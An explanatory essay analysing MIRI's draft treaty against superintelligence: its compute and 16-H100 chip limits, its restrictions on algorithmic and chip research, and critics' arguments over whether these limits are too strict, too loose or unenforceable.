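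Much of that room has probably gone, so the same limit would be riskier today. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since August 2025, 10^24 FLOP now achieves what about 4 × 10^24 FLOP did then, which is slightly more than DeepSeek used.

MIRI also wanted to avoid restricting ordinary users. A training run of 10^22 FLOP on rented H100s costs about $31,000 at the median rental price for November 2026, so nobody would start one by accident.

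A reader of MIRI's explanation noted that the ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and warned that politicians might therefore dismiss it. The reader also suspected that the existing thresholds reflect what was politically possible more than safety analysis. MIRI agreed and said that it had concentrated on safety. But because nobody knows the compute floor, a safety analysis can only justify a cautious number, not a precise one.

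### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed limit on chips, like a fixed compute threshold, protects less each year. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then to give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

The table shows how long the limit would take to shrink to the 16-bit speed of one RTX 5090. The 20-fold rate is Scher's best guess for how fast other developers catch up with an existing ability.

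| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the limit is one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|
| 3× | 3.9 years |
| 6× | 2.4 years |
| 10× | 1.9 years |
| 20× | 1.4 years |

Governments would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether that is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They therefore want to slow the fall in compute requirements by restricting the research that causes it.

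The draft restricts work on training methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and methods of training across many sites that could let someone develop superintelligence outside supervised facilities. The technical body would allow some of this research under supervision and ban the rest. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

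Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A steady decline would give governments time to lower the limit, but a sudden drop might come without warning. They also concede that their treaty would not withstand a completely different kind of AI, such as one modelled on the brain, that might need little hardware from the start.

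A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on large clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and a small team working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

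The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even a private person. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Inspectors can also track the uranium or plutonium that nuclear weapons need, whereas a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics.

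MIRI warned that a research ban would be harder to verify if many people had an AI that could do AI research. An AI system has already improved nanochat's training by itself, and AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Tracking a few thousand people would no longer cover all the people and AI systems that might find a better method.

### Is the limit too strict?

One critic thought 16 chips far too few. At 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, matching the largest training run of the time would take:

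5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

The critic argued that smaller runs should be allowed because that run hadn't caused a catastrophe. In the critic's view, a cluster that would take 50 years to match that run would be slow enough, even if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold. A limit set this way would permit 64 H100s.

MIRI answered that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target, because its ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the target its critic used. It added that computing with 8-bit numbers would double the chips' speed. Another reader doubted that training methods would improve only tenfold in 50 years. If the computation needed to train a model falls threefold each year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years.

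Matching the best models also doesn't require matching the largest run. With GPT-5's fifth of the compute, the critic's figure falls to 400 years.

The critic is right that nobody could simply repeat a frontier training run on 16 H100s. Together the chips have 1,280 GB of memory, about a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 needed during training, and current models are often larger. A limit of 64 chips might well be safe if the research ban worked perfectly. But on MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so raising the chip limit makes sense only if the treaty also raises the limit on training.

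### Or far too loose?

Another critic thought that superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which would take 27 hours on one H100 or 16 days on an RTX 5090 at 35% utilisation. No inspector could prevent such a run, so the critic wanted a plan that doesn't depend on preventing it.

The critic gave no calculation, and 10^20 FLOP is only about twice what nanochat used to match GPT-2 and a tenth of the lowest brain-based figure for training a human-level AI. But the argument holds equally well with 10^21 FLOP, which one card could also perform.

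The draft treaty can protect against such a method only by keeping people from discovering it. Once somebody knows the method, the treaty offers no protection, because the training run would be a hundred times below the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues expect the treaty to be enough if governments adopt it soon, but they warn that technical changes could undermine it if governments wait. In the critic's scenario, even prompt adoption might be too late, and a treaty limited to large clusters would do no better.

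### Can anyone police clusters this small?

Scher and colleagues say that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Satellites and electricity records help little at that size, so authorities would have to depend on owners' reports, sales records, payments for surrendered chips and people who report violations.

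MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It chose the number anyway because it gave more weight to the danger of setting the limits too high.

The draft treaty's text gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but the plan for carrying it out allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. The effective limit might therefore be closer to 100 chips than to 16 for the first two years. On MIRI's assumptions, 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 117 days.

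A limit that inspectors can't fully enforce may still do some good. Universities and companies would mostly obey it, and a researcher would have trouble finding colleagues, funding or a publisher for banned work. It would do much less to stop a government determined to cheat.

Plan A, a rival proposal, comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could hide 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so large because the world would have far more chips by then. Whether private groups may keep 16 chips or 64 matters little by comparison.

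### Cost and intrusion

According to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of about 16 H100s. A laboratory with more chips than the limit allows could still own them but might have to move them to a supervised data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a mild burden, since many researchers already use rented chips remotely.

The rules for training runs are more intrusive. A project that spends $31,000 on rented chips would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who could also examine its data, which might include patients' records or trade secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away and requires a log of who sees it, but a hospital or company might still reasonably refuse to take part. The larger drawback is that everyone would go without better general AI for as long as the ban lasted.

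Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, answers critics who fear that chip controls would lead to a surveillance state. He says Plan A would treat AI chips much as the United States treats addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and buyers would register and accept inspections, and chips might cost a few per cent more. Plan A also exempts home computers, because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. If the total were on course to double from today's level, governments could tax consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI.

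The comparison with medicines works well for chip factories and large data centres, which are few and easy to find. It is less convincing for MIRI's limit, because authorities would have to look for clusters small enough to fit in a university laboratory. Scher and colleagues list undercover operations and rewards for informants among the possible methods. Police use such methods against illegal drugs, and critics of the limit fear roughly this kind of enforcement.

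Another objection is that the same chips have many harmless uses. One critic, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The draft treaty partly allows for this problem by relying on inspectors at first, in the hope that better monitoring technology will follow.

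Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the current race is a greater threat to liberty, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. This argument depends on superintelligence being close. If it is decades away, people would live under the inspections all that time to prevent something nobody could yet build.
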